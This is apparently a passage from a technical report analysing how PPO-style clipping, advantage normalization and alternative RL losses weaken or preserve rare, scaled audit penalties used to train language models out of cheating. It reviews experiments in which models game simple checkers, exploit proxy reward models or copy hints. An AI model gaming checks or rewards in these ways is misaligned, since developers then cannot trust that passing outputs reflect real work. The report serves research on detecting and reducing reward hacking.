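A penalty lowers one output's probability, so the total probability of the others must rise by the same amount. The penalty doesn't specify which of them should become more likely, whereas a bonus is applied to the output that should.

If a model cheats on a puzzle 10% of the time, solves it honestly 30% of the time and gives a wrong answer 60% of the time, one capped penalty reduces cheating to 8%. If the remaining outputs keep their proportions, correct answers rise to 30.7% and wrong ones to 61.3%. Ten capped penalties reduce cheating to about 1% but raise correct answers to only 33%. One capped bonus for correct answers raises them to 36% and reduces cheating to 9.1%.

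The two signals therefore suit different goals. The penalty works for a developer who accepts wrong answers but not cheating. But if part of the 60% is another kind of cheating that the audits have not caught yet, the penalty makes that kind slightly more common too, unless the network treats the two kinds of cheating as similar enough for the penalty to carry over.

Persistent penalties also spread the policy over more outputs. NGRPO modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a variant of PPO that has no critic and uses the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline, so the advantages in each group add up to zero. *NGRPO* adds an imaginary answer with the maximum reward to each group, so the real answers' advantages always have a negative sum. The paper describes this as a constant pressure toward exploration that can destabilize training, and gives it as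 the reason for its tighter bound on penalties.

### Clipping and the variety of outputs

Park and colleagues, whose theorem for random rewards came up in the previous section, also measured the effect in language models. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it nearly always picks the same one.

To first order, the change in entropy after one step is proportional to

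P(below) × ( E[Q] − E[Q | below] ) − P(above) × ( E[Q] − E[Q | above] ),

where "below" and "above" mean that a token's ratio has passed the lower or upper bound, and Q = π × (log π + entropy) for a token of probability π. Q is high for likely tokens, so both brackets are positive when the tokens outside the range are mostly unlikely ones. Park and colleagues note that it is possible to construct exceptions. In their estimates for two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, both brackets stayed positive throughout training.

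The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, but rewarded each answer with a coin flip, so any consistent change in entropy had to come from the training method. Training used GRPO with groups of eight answers, a batch size of 512 and 16 policy updates per batch, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. With both clipping bounds at the standard distance of 0.2 from a ratio of 1, entropy fell, so the upper bound had the stronger effect. Tightening the lower bound raised entropy, and a sufficiently tight one balanced the two effects.

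Entropy also fell when the reward distribution was a 30% or 70% chance of success, or a normal distribution. It fell in all three model families tested, Qwen, Llama and OLMo, although the OLMo runs used a clip range of 0.1 because training was slow. The theorem assumes symmetric rewards, so it doesn't cover the runs at 30% and 70%.

The next experiments used real rewards for correct answers. As with random rewards, removing the upper bound raised entropy relative to standard clipping, and removing the lower bound reduced it. Real rewards also reduce entropy on their own because they suppress incorrect reasoning. With no upper bound and a lower bound of 0.8, entropy rose in the coin-flip runs but fell in the real-reward runs. Raising the lower bound to 0.85 kept entropy roughly steady, and tighter bounds could make it rise out of control.

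The settings with higher entropy gave about the same average accuracy over eight attempts per problem, but a higher chance that at least one was correct. With standard clipping, that chance fell during training. In a larger 7-billion-parameter model, some clip settings improved both measures over 32 attempts.

*BAPO* (2025), which studies training on data from other versions of the policy, found effects in the same directions. Raising the upper bound improved performance and counteracted the fall in entropy, while loosening the lower bound worsened performance and sped up that fall.

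None of these experiments scaled the rewards by an audit rate, but the same mechanism stopped the two running examples at 8% and 12%. In those examples, the outputs that audits missed pulled the ratio back toward the clip range. If a good behaviour was rare at first, this pull makes it harder for the model to keep the behaviour after discovering it. DAPO's higher upper bound delays the pull until the ratio reaches 1.28.

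### How often audits find the behaviour

As penalties succeed, a fixed audit rate catches fewer violations, while a successful bonus produces more good outputs for the audits to find.

The previous section followed a violation rate through batches of 1,000 outputs, assuming that the rate fell by 20% after each batch that contained a caught violation. The same assumption for bonuses is that the rate of the rewarded behaviour rises by 20% after each batch in which an audit finds it. Both behaviours start at a rate of 10%, and 1% of outputs are audited.

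| | Penalty: from 10% to below 2% | Bonus: from 10% to above 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capped updates needed | 8 | 9 |
| Average number of batches | 24 | 11 |
| Chance of a useful audit in the first batch | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of a useful audit before the last update | 19% | 99% |

The fivefold fall takes fewer capped updates than the fivefold rise, but more than twice as many batches. Most of the extra batches go to the last few updates, when each batch contains only about 20 to 30 violations.

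Rewards from an automatic check can make this worse. In Li and colleagues' number puzzle, an uncaught cheat earns a high reward, so the violation rate tends to rise whenever the audits find nothing. If it rises by 1% of its current value in each such batch, and capped updates cut it by 20% in each batch with a caught violation, the rises and falls cancel when about 4.3% of batches contain a caught violation. The violation rate then settles at about 0.4% of outputs if 1% of outputs are audited, and at about 4.4% if 0.1% are audited.

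Inverse-probability scaling should have made the violation rate at which training settles independent of the audit rate. But with the clip and small steps, auditing a tenth as often leaves ten times as many violations, and a larger fine does not help. A developer could respond by auditing more as violations become rarer, or by sending the expert outputs that a cheap detector flags as suspicious. In both cases, dividing each fine by that output's audit probability keeps the average fine correct, as long as every violation has some chance of being audited.

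## Token-level clipping and its alternatives in language-model training

The calculations so far used one ratio per output, but PPO and GRPO usually clip the ratio of each token (a word or part of a word) separately. An audit gives one verdict on the whole response, and GRPO assigns every token in it the same advantage. The influence of an audited reward after clipping therefore depends on how the probability changes it causes are spread across the tokens.

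### One verdict, many ratios

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so changes in log-probability add up. If each of 200 tokens loses 0.01 in log-probability, the response loses 2 and becomes about 7 times less likely. The clip has no effect, because each token's ratio is about 0.99, well above the lower bound of 0.8. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, shows that a ratio of 1.1 on every token makes a 10-token response about 2.6 times as likely and a 100-token response about 13,780 times as likely.

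The result is different when the change in log-probability is concentrated in a few tokens. For example, PPO might take four steps on an audited penalty, each of which would lower the response's log-probability by 2 without the clip. With ε = 0.2 and the simple model from earlier, which leaves out the factor r, the clip has these effects.

| Tokens that share the push | Change per token in each step | Active steps | Total change for the response | Retained share |
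| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | −0.01 | 4 | −8 | 100% |
| 10 | −0.2 | 2 | −4 | 50% |
| 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 | 25% |

Real responses are probably closer to the lower rows. If the log-odds of each chosen token were a separate parameter, a gradient step would change the token's log-probability in proportion to (1 − p)², where p is its probability. That factor is 0.49 for a token with 30% probability and 0.0001 for one with 99%. Many tokens are almost certain given the text before them, so most of the change in log-probability falls on the few uncertain ones. These are also the tokens where a response can turn toward or away from cheating.

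Two studies with ordinary rewards found that the clip mostly affects rare tokens. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax's report on its reasoning model, describes words such as "However" and "Wait", which often mark a fork in the reasoning. Because these words were rare, their ratios rose quickly, and the clip removed their gradient after the first of 16 updates per batch. In the simple model, such a token keeps only a sixteenth of its unclipped push. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found that an upper bound of 1.2 mainly clipped connectives such as "therefore", "if" and "but". Raising the bound to 1.28 clipped far fewer tokens, mostly common ones such as "is", "the" and commas.

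PPO with a critic distributes the audit result differently across tokens. Lambert describes the usual method, generalized advantage estimation, which passes each reward prediction error back to earlier tokens, multiplying it by about 0.95 per token. Suppose the critic predicts −0.1 throughout the response and an audit then gives −100 at the end. The last token gets an advantage of −99.9, but a token 100 places earlier gets only −0.59. If the model decided early in a long response to cheat, the probability ratio of the deciding token may never reach the clipping bound, while clipping reduces the penalty on the closing tokens.

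A critic that learned to recognize cheating would change this. Its prediction would drop from −0.1 to −1 at the deciding token, giving that token an advantage of about −0.9 in every cheating response, audited or not. The token would have the same advantage if every response were checked, and it is small enough to stay inside the clip range. But the critic would have to learn to recognize cheating from the same rare rewards of −100, and GRPO and most of the newer methods have no critic.

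### How often the clip is active

The number of updates can exceed Lambert's range of 2 to 6 epochs, because each epoch can contain several minibatches. *MiniMax-M1* used 16 updates per batch. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) split each batch into four minibatches. *ASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used three epochs of four minibatches, or 12 updates, in its first experiments.

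The share of tokens that the clip affects is often small. *Back to Basics* (2024) reported that, in training on human preferences, the clip was active less than 5% of the time per batch, and that turning it off either made no difference or slightly improved performance. Liu, Liu and colleagues measured a clipping rate of about 0.3% for models that had only been pretrained. In his course, Lambert treats clipping 5% to 30% of tokens as healthy, and clipping 0% or more than 50% as a warning sign.

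These averages give little information about audited samples. In the running example, only one response in 1,000 carries a scaled penalty. Even if the clip removed the gradient from every token in that response, it would add only about 0.1 percentage points to the clipping rate, assuming responses of equal length. To see how the clip affects audited responses, a developer would have to measure their clipping rate separately.

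Li lists several reasons why ratios can also differ from 1 before the first update. The program that generates responses may use different software from the training program, or lower numerical precision. In asynchronous systems, which generate and train at the same time, the responses may come from an older version of the policy. MiniMax's engineers found a precision mismatch large enough to stop the reward from rising, and fixed it by computing the model's output layer at higher precision.

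The effect of clipping on an audited response depends on which old probabilities the ratio uses. In what Li calls bypass mode, the ratio compares the current policy with the probabilities recorded during generation. If a penalized token already has a ratio of 0.75 when training starts, it gets no penalty even on the first step. In decoupled mode, the training program recomputes the old probabilities before the first update, so every ratio starts at 1. A separate fixed weight, usually with an upper limit such as 2, corrects for the difference between the recorded and recomputed probabilities. In the earlier example of a slow expert, where cheating had become 3.5 times as likely by the time of the verdict, decoupled mode with that limit applies the penalty at twice its scaled size and then clips as usual.

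The clip therefore matters for audits when training takes several steps per batch, a few uncertain tokens account for most of the gradient, and the scaled reward is not reduced before the update.

### Normalization can remove the scaling first

Many language-model methods reduce the scaled reward before using it in the update. Normalizing within a minibatch erases the size of a penalty, as an earlier example showed. GRPO, as Zheng and colleagues and most others write it, has the same effect because it divides rewards by each group's standard deviation.

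When an audit fines one response in a group of eight to the same prompt and the other seven receive 0, the fined response gets a normalized advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whether the fine is 1 or 100. Normalization therefore cancels the inverse-probability scaling. A group with a single violation gets the same advantages under full checking, but at an audit rate of 1% the violation is fined only 1% as often, so its average effect on the update, before any clipping, is 1% of what full checking would give.

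Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps part of the scaling. In the running example with 1,000 outputs, one caught violation has a normalized advantage of about −32, compared with −3 for each violation under full checking, so the difference is about tenfold instead of 111-fold. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend this combination of a group mean and a batch standard deviation for ordinary rewards. However, they found that normalizing entirely by batch often made performance collapse when a few outliers dominated the advantages. Their rewards were 0 and 1, and a caught violation at an audit rate of 1% is a much more extreme outlier.

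Other preprocessing has the same effect. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) rescales the rewards in each batch to lie between 0 and 1, so a batch with rewards of 0 and −100 ends up with the same rescaled rewards as one with 0 and −1.

A developer who wants the size of the fine to affect the update can subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the group's standard deviation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes training a 30-billion-parameter model this way, though with ordinary rewards. The comparisons below assume advantages computed this way.

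### Dropping the clip: REINFORCE

*MiniMax-M1* gives a general formula that covers most of the alternatives. For each token, the gradient is

weight × mask × A × ∇ log π.

A weight and a mask, which is either 0 or 1, multiply each token's policy gradient. In PPO, the weight is the ratio r, and the mask is 0 for tokens where clipping removes the gradient. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, has no clipping and sets both to 1 for every token, so an audited violation contributes −99.9 × ∇ log π to every step.

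If training reuses a batch, the usual correction is to keep r as the weight, which gives the loss

−stopgrad(r) × A × log π.

The stop-gradient makes the program treat r as a fixed number. Li explains that the ratio only corrects for the sample having come from an older policy. If the program also differentiated r, the gradient would gain an extra term, log π × ∇r, that is not part of the policy gradient. With the stop-gradient, the gradient is rA ∇ log π, the same as PPO's gradient inside the clip range.

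Li also describes a version that uses one weight for the whole response, the product of all its token ratios. Without a limit on the weight, this correction is unbiased, but it is noisier than using one weight per token. It also weakens a penalty quickly. If the first step lowers the log-probability of 200 tokens by 0.01 each, the response has only 14% of its original weight in the second step, although each token's own ratio is still 0.99. For responses that have become more likely, Li gives typical upper limits of 2 to 10 on the weight. One variant discards responses above the limit instead of capping their weight, which also discards any audit verdicts on them.

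REINFORCE keeps the full effect of a scaled reward, including its noise. In the running example with 1,000 outputs, the summed gradient averages −90 under both full checking and 1% audits, but its standard deviation is about 7.6 under full checking and about 90 under audits. PPO has the same noise on its first step. Later PPO steps add less noise because the clip removes the caught violation's gradient, whereas REINFORCE repeats the same audit draw on every step.

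*Back to Basics* supports using REINFORCE for ordinary rewards. It reports that turning off PPO's clip did not hurt performance, and neither did removing the ratio as well. The paper attributes this to the policy changing slowly from one batch to the next. Scaling a reward up a hundredfold makes large policy changes more likely, so the result may not carry over to rare audits.

### Capping the weight: CISPO

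MiniMax developed Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO) after finding that token clipping held back its model's reasoning. (IS stands for importance sampling, the method of correcting for samples from another policy.) CISPO removes the mask and limits only the weight:

−stopgrad( clip(r, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) ) × A × log π.

MiniMax set no lower limit on the weight and tuned only the upper one. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which trains models to bargain, caps the weight at 5.

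CISPO caps the ratio but not the advantage. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which presents a method for combining several rewards, derives in its own setting that multiplying a group's advantages by a constant multiplies its CISPO gradient by the same constant. A violation with an advantage of −99.9 therefore starts with 111 times the gradient of a fully checked one. After the large first step in the earlier example, its ratio has dropped to 0.433, but it still contributes −43.3 × ∇ log π, whereas under PPO it would contribute nothing.

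For penalties, CISPO without a lower limit is the same as unclipped training, because a falling ratio never reaches the upper cap. Lambert's teaching code also sets a lower limit, which keeps the weight from falling below 1 − ε and makes repeated penalties stronger. For bonuses, the cap limits the weight but the updates continue, so a rare token with a large bonus keeps getting strong pushes until its probability nears 100%. The cap therefore controls noise from changes in the policy but not from the audit draw.

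MiniMax compared CISPO with GRPO and DAPO by training a 32-billion-parameter model on math problems. CISPO scored higher on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, after the same number of steps, and matched DAPO's score in half as many steps. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* cites a 2025 comparison by Khatri and colleagues in which CISPO had the best long-run performance among recent language-model algorithms. MiniMax continued to use CISPO in its later models, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026).

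### One ratio per response: GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, matches the unit of clipping to the unit of reward. Zheng and colleagues argue that a reward for a whole response calls for a correction at the same level. Their ratio is the geometric mean of the T token ratios in a response:

s = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T)^(1/T).

The clipped surrogate then uses s in place of r. While s is inside the clipping range, each token gets the gradient (s × A / T) × ∇ log π, so all tokens have equal weight. If s leaves the range in the direction the advantage favours, every token in the response loses its gradient.

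Averaging makes the ratio move very little, so GSPO needs a much narrower clipping range. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. For a 200-token response, the lower bound corresponds to a fall of about 6% in the response's probability. In the earlier table, one step's push of −2 would take s to 0.99, far past that bound, so under GSPO the scaled reward would count in full on the first step and not at all afterward in all three rows.

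GSPO limits a single token less tightly as responses get longer. If no other token moves, a single deciding token can lose 0.0003 × T in log-probability before GSPO clips the response, compared with 0.223 under ordinary token clipping. GSPO therefore allows a larger drop in responses longer than about 740 tokens. In a 20,000-token response, the token could become about 400 times less likely before clipping took effect.

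Zheng and colleagues found that GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned more efficiently. In GRPO-style training of a smaller model, Wang, Liu and colleagues measured an average ratio per response of about 1.0004, which is GSPO's upper bound. So ordinary updates can reach the bound, and an audited response with a hundredfold reward would almost certainly pass it on the first step.

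GSPO's main advantage was stability in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts (the "experts") for each token. In a 30-billion-parameter model, each update changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response, which made token ratios fluctuate. GRPO had to work around this by storing and reusing the original choice of experts, but GSPO did not. Zheng and colleagues also credit GSPO with improvements in the Qwen3 models.

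*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* removed the weight s from GSPO but kept its mask, and the learning curves mostly overlapped with those of full GSPO. The mask therefore seems to provide most of GSPO's benefit, but it also stops audited responses from contributing to the update. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) reports that GSPO often needs tight bounds to stay stable, and that these bounds may hold back learning.

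### Reversed ratios: ASPO

ASPO (Asymmetric Importance Sampling Policy Optimization) weights good tokens by 1/r, the reversed ratio from the earlier discussion of bonuses. A good token whose probability has fallen from 90% to 10% gets a weight of 9, compared with 1/9 in PPO. ASPO limits extreme weights without removing the gradient.

ASPO keeps PPO's mask, so it does little for audited samples. Penalized tokens have the same weight and the same lower bound as in PPO. A rewarded token still loses its gradient once its ratio passes the upper bound, which a hundredfold bonus can cause in one step. The reversed weight matters only when a good token has become less likely, for example because other samples lowered its probability or the expert's verdict came late. The weight could then multiply an audited bonus of +99.9 by a factor of several, which would add to the noise.

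In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ASPO averaged 59.3% on six math benchmarks and 31.0% on coding problems, compared with 53.5% and 26.8% for DAPO. Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a version of GRPO with all weights set to 1 and the mask unchanged. Its best accuracy was about 0.4 points lower, within the range of random variation. They conclude that the mask is the key part of PPO's clip, but that experiment did not remove it. MiniMax removed the mask and got better results, but used a different model and capped the weights.

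### A hundredfold reward under each method

The next table covers one deciding token in a 200-token response. As before, there are four steps, each of which raises or lowers the token's log-probability by about 0.005 under full checking. The audit rate is 1%, and the advantages keep their full size. Each percentage compares the token's average movement over audit draws with its movement under full checking.

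| Method | Penalty | Bonus | Can the clip switch the token off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token clipping (PPO, GRPO) | 25% | 25% | Yes |
| REINFORCE, weight 1 | 100% | 100% | No |
| REINFORCE, weight r | 61% | 770% | No |
| CISPO, weight capped at 5 | 61% | 283% | No |
| GSPO | 25% | 25% | Yes, with the whole response |
| ASPO | 25% | 25% | Yes |

The table's calculations don't cap a token's probability at 100%, so the two largest figures are too high. They still show that, without a mask, bonuses can become far too strong when training reuses a batch. REINFORCE with a weight of 1 matches full checking only because this model omits the harm from large steps, such as the collapses in the multi-epoch experiments described earlier.

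None of the comparisons of CISPO, GSPO and ASPO tested rare, scaled rewards. Zheng and colleagues define GSPO's rewards as lying between 0 and 1, and the CISPO and ASPO results come from ordinary math and coding tasks. The comparisons show that each method can train capable models when nearly every response gets a score of ordinary size, but they leave open whether a few penalties scaled up a hundredfold would reduce cheating under CISPO or make training unstable.

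## What experiments with rare audits show

Three studies from 2026 trained language models with random audits and enlarged the penalties or corrections to make up for the unaudited outputs. Rare audits caused trouble mostly by adding noise, whereas the calculations earlier in this report predict that the ratio clip makes them too weak. None of the studies varied the clip range or the number of epochs, so they do not test this prediction directly.

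### Whether the clip could act

The clip cannot act on the first gradient step of each batch, so how much it could affect a study's results depends on the loss and on the number of gradient steps per batch.

Moya and colleagues took at most one step per batch with the plain policy gradient, so their runs had no ratio clip. Li and colleagues used GRPO with the clipped surrogate and a clip range of 0.2. In their programming environment, each batch got one step, so the clip had no effect. In their number puzzle, each batch got two steps, and the clip could act only on the second. The paper does not specify whether the second step reused the outputs from the first. If it did, an audited output would keep at least half of the influence it would have had without the clip.

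Wang and colleagues used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), whose baseline for each output is the average reward of the other outputs for the same prompt. Standard RLOO has no ratio clip, but their runs may have had one. They trained with verl, a library that can combine RLOO's baseline with PPO's clipped loss, and they do not report the loss, clip range or number of epochs.

| Study | Loss | Clip range | Steps per batch | Could the clip act? |
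| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | RLOO, exact loss not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Unknown |
| Li and colleagues, programming | Clipped surrogate | 0.2 | 1 | No |
| Li and colleagues, number puzzle | Clipped surrogate | 0.2 | 2 | On the second step |
| Moya and colleagues | Plain policy gradient | None | At most 1 | No |

Li and colleagues also capped the norm of the whole gradient at 1 and used AdamW, an adaptive optimizer. They note that with such methods, an unbiased gradient does not guarantee an unbiased update, even with one step per batch.

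### Less cheating, but worse answers

In Wang and colleagues' audit experiment, a model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on scores from a weaker reward model, and the average of two stronger reward models served as the expert. An unaudited output received the weaker model's score, and an audited one received the expert's score minus a penalty for any excess beyond the tolerance. The penalty per unit of excess was 1/q, where q is the audit rate, so their product was always 1.

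Here, only the fine is scaled by the inverse of the audit probability. The expert's score is not scaled when it replaces the cheap one, so rarer audits also bring less of the expert's judgment into training.

After 600 steps, two judge models compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 300 prompts. The table gives averages over three runs, or two for the last row. The last column is the share of the cheap score's gain that the expert's score did not match, and it is negative when the expert's score rose more.

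| Audit rate | Fine per unit | Win rate against the starting model | Unmatched share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| 5% | none | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| 100% | none | 0.757 | −0.26 |

The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065), whereas Becker's model predicts the same win rate at audit rates of 2%, 5% and 20%. Nearly all of the rise came between 2% and 5%. At 2%, the win rate was barely higher than with no audits.

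Wang and colleagues attribute part of this to noise. The lowest advantage in training was −28.7 at an audit rate of 2%, compared with −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. They argue that a few fined samples dominated each update, whereas a cap would give those samples too little influence.

The last column of the table fits their explanation better than it fits a cap. Audits at 2% lowered the unmatched share by 0.21, about 70% of the reduction at 20%. If a clip had stopped every fined output at the same ratio, fines at 2% could have had as little as a tenth of the effect of fines at 20%. The 2% fines discouraged the model from exploiting the proxy score, but its answers hardly improved.

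No run isolates the effect of the noise, though, because auditing 20% of outputs also replaced ten times as many scores with expert ones as auditing 2% did. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the expert scores alone by auditing 5% of outputs without any fine. This raised the win rate by only 0.014, and they concluded that the fines caused most of the improvement. They did not repeat the test at 20%, where four times as many outputs would get the expert's score.

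Li and colleagues found a similar split in their number puzzle. They started from a 3-billion-parameter model that was cheating in about a quarter of its outputs, trained it for 40 steps, and audited 28% of the answers that passed the simple check. One set of runs audited answers at random and applied inverse-probability scaling, so a caught cheat received −5.94. Another set used Li and colleagues' own design, which audits whole groups of answers to the same prompt, starting with the groups where the fewest answers passed. Each caught cheat in these runs received a fixed reward of −0.8, the same as under full checking. This design is biased because cheats in groups with many passes are rarely audited.

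Both designs brought cheating below 1% of outputs in the last ten steps of all three runs. But on 1,000 new problems, the models trained with inverse-probability scaling were less accurate than those trained with the biased design, by 6.1, 11.8 and 7.3 percentage points. Models trained with full checking, whose rewards the scaled rewards match on average, stayed within about two points of the biased design, so the lower accuracy did not come from the full-checking rewards.

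Part of the gap came from answers that hit the length limit. These made up 3.3% to 13.9% of answers after training with scaled rewards and 0.2% to 1.6% after training with the biased design. Among answers with a readable result, the gap was still 4.5 to 5.9 points.

One group of eight answers shows how much noise a 28% audit rate adds. Suppose four are cheats and four are ordinary failures, which receive 0.2. Under full checking, each cheat has an advantage of −0.5 and each failure +0.5. With random audits, the chance that exactly one of the cheats is caught is about 42%. In that case the advantages are

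- −5.75 for the caught cheat,
- +1.39 for each of the three uncaught cheats,
- +0.39 for each failure.

The caught cheat's advantage is 11.5 times as large as under full checking, and the uncaught cheats are reinforced more strongly than they would be with no audit (+0.5).

A second unbiased method supports the noise explanation. It audits a whole group with probability q and adds the resulting change in the group's advantages, divided by q:

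corrected advantage = A(simple check) + (1/q) × ( A(full checking) − A(simple check) ).

An unaudited group keeps its advantages from the simple check. On average, the result equals that of full checking, and its variance is (1 − q)/q times the square of the change, where q is the audit rate. That factor is 2.6 when q is 28% and 99 when q is 1%. In the number puzzle, this method reduced cheating to between 0.35% and 2.19%, but its accuracy on new problems was 8.0 to 11.5 points below the biased design's.

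Li and colleagues then changed only how they allocated audits. They gave groups with few passes a higher audit probability, and each correction still used its own group's probability, so the average update stayed the same. Accuracy rose by 6.8 points, to within 1.2 points of the biased design. They had used 5,250 expert labels, on top of the training budget of about 1,500, to choose probabilities that would reduce the variance, and they ran this version only once.

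They conclude that the accuracy loss comes from the randomness of the estimate and the allocation of the audits, but say they have not identified which part of the randomness causes the loss. The ratio clip remains a possible contributor in the number puzzle. Having fewer extreme corrections reduces noise, but it also means that fewer outputs move past the clip bound before the second step and fewer gradients exceed the length limit. Rerunning the experiment with a different clip range would help separate these effects.

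### Whether larger corrections can replace audits

Inverse-probability scaling relies on a few large corrections having the same effect as many small ones. The programming environment tests this without interference from the clip, since each batch got only one step.

With an audit budget of 10%, cheats made up 40.2% and 45.0% of late outputs in two runs of the biased design, because the unscaled penalties could not outweigh the rewards for uncaught cheats. With a budget of 20%, late cheating fell to 0.12% and 0.27%. Li and colleagues then went back to the 10% budget and multiplied the change that each audit made to its group's advantages by 3.1, which brought cheating down to 0.04%. With the unbiased group method, which multiplies that change by 10 at this audit rate, cheating was 0.82%. Each of these last two results comes from a single run.

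When the penalty itself was raised from −2.5 to −11.5, cheating fell to 2.0% about halfway through training but rose to 10.2% by the end. This environment normalizes advantages within each group, which removes much of a penalty's size. The factor of 3.1 was applied after normalization, so normalization did not shrink it.

Moya and colleagues tested lower audit rates in their digit-replacement task, where the model can cheat by copying a hint. At first, the model answered 30.5% of test prompts correctly and cheated on 39.1%. After each training step, they applied a separate correction in a direction estimated from the audits to reduce cheating. Before applying it, they removed the part that would change how often the checker accepts an answer. The table gives averages over five runs of 20 rounds, with 16 outputs per round.

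| Share of accepted answers audited | Audits per run | Correct | Cheats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, no correction | 0 | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 72 | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| 50% | not stated | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 293 | 97.2% | 1.7% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers thus gave almost the same result as auditing all of them. But this is weak evidence for inverse-probability scaling. The estimate of the correction divides each caught cheat's contribution by the audit rate q, but Moya and colleagues then rescale the correction to the length of the optimizer's own step, or to a fixed minimum if the step is shorter. Every term in the estimate contains the same factor 1/q, so the rescaling cancels it. A batch with a caught cheat gets a correction of that length whether the audit rate is 25% or 1%.

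The experiment therefore shows how a correction of limited size performs, much like a heavily clipped penalty. The correction worked at a 25% audit rate because most batches contained a caught cheat. At the starting cheating rate, about 81% of batches of 16 outputs would contain one. With a 1% audit rate, only about 6% would, or roughly one batch in a 20-round run. The cheats were also alike, so catching one could discourage the others.

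The method worked less well in Li and colleagues' number puzzle. The original version made the policy collapse within one step, so they adapted it to their optimizer. With a 28% audit rate, cheating under the adapted version rose to 64.8% of late outputs. When they left out the step that protects the acceptance rate, cheating fell instead to 15.2%. They ran each version once.

### The case for a cap

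Noise also gives a reason to want some limit on heavily scaled samples. In the running example, the variance of the reward under full checking is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 1% audits, an output has a 0.1% chance of receiving −100, so the variance is

0.001 × 100² − 0.1² = 10 − 0.01 = 9.99,

or 111 times as large. More generally, for a violation rate v and an audit rate q, it is v/q − v².

When every output is checked, the average reward of a batch of 1,000 outputs has a standard error of about 0.01. With 1% audits, the standard error is 0.1, as large as the average itself. The next table shows how many outputs are needed to match the precision of 1,000 fully checked ones.

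| Audit rate | Variance of the reward | Outputs needed | Audits among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.09 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 5,400 | 1,090 |
| 5% | 1.99 | 22,100 | 1,110 |
| 2% | 4.99 | 55,400 | 1,110 |
| 1% | 9.99 | 111,000 | 1,110 |

Each audit is nearly as informative at 1% as under full checking. The noise comes from having few audits in a batch.

Earlier research on robotics tasks suggests PPO benefits from limiting extreme samples. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of the variation in PPO's gradients came from rare extreme values on eight simulated control tasks. On the first step of each batch, the extreme gradients came entirely from extreme advantages, nearly all of them negative. In later steps on the same batch, extreme ratios also contributed.

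Garg and colleagues then switched on PPO's safeguards one at a time and found that the clip offset most of the extremes caused by the ratios but did not reduce those in the advantages. When they limited the size of negative advantages, with a threshold tuned for each task, performance improved on five of the eight tasks. Without PPO's clipping, increasing the number of epochs from 10 to 20 or 30 worsened performance and made training unstable.

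Garg and colleagues also replaced three of PPO's safeguards (the ratio clip, the clip on the critic's loss and the limit on gradient length) with a robust average. They split each batch into blocks, averaged the gradient within each block, and took a geometric median of the block averages, which a few extreme blocks cannot move far. This method performed close to standard PPO on seven of the eight tasks. They take this as support for their conjecture that PPO's safeguards work mainly by controlling extreme gradients.

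The robotics tasks differ from audits because the extreme advantages in them were apparently errors. Garg and colleagues suggest that the critic overestimated the value of actions with negative advantages, so reducing the influence of those advantages removed a mistake. An audited violation has an advantage as extreme as −99.9 because it stands for 99 others that nobody checked.

A robust average that takes the geometric median of block gradients would discard a single caught violation. Suppose the running example's batch of 1,000 outputs contains one caught violation and we split it into eight blocks. The block with the violation has an average gradient of about −0.72, and the other seven have averages near zero. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it is also near zero, whereas checking every output gives an average gradient of −0.09. The audit would affect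 the update only if about half of the blocks contained a caught violation.

PPO's clip is milder because a caught violation contributes its full gradient to the first step and loses only its repeated contributions in later epochs. Those repeats add no new information about the rule, since every epoch reuses the same audit draw.

### Bias against variance

The model with one parameter per sample can be used to compare the weight the clip removes with the noise it prevents. With the earlier settings of four steps of 0.005, full checking lowers a violation's log-probability by 0.02. When 1% of samples are audited, a caught violation's log-probability falls by 2 without the clip and by 0.5 with it, while an uncaught violation's does not change.

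| | Average movement | Variance | Mean squared error against 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the clip | 0.02 | 0.0396 | 0.0396 |
| With the clip | 0.005 | 0.0025 | 0.0027 |

For a single violation, clipping makes the error about 15 times smaller, although it removes three quarters of the average push. Averaging over many violations reduces the noise but doesn't restore the missing push. If all violations share parameters completely, the clipped and unclipped updates have equal error at about 165 violations. The running example has 100 violations per batch, so the clipped update is more accurate within one batch and the unclipped update is more accurate over two or more, provided the policy changes little between batches.

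This comparison leaves out the damage that one very large step can do to a neural network, and accounting for it would favour the clip. It also treats the part of the update lost to clipping as a harmless delay. That would be reasonable if audits were the only source of reward, because a developer could train on more batches. But when a simple check rewards every uncaught cheat, clipping a few large penalties while leaving many small rewards untouched can change whether training encourages or discourages cheating.

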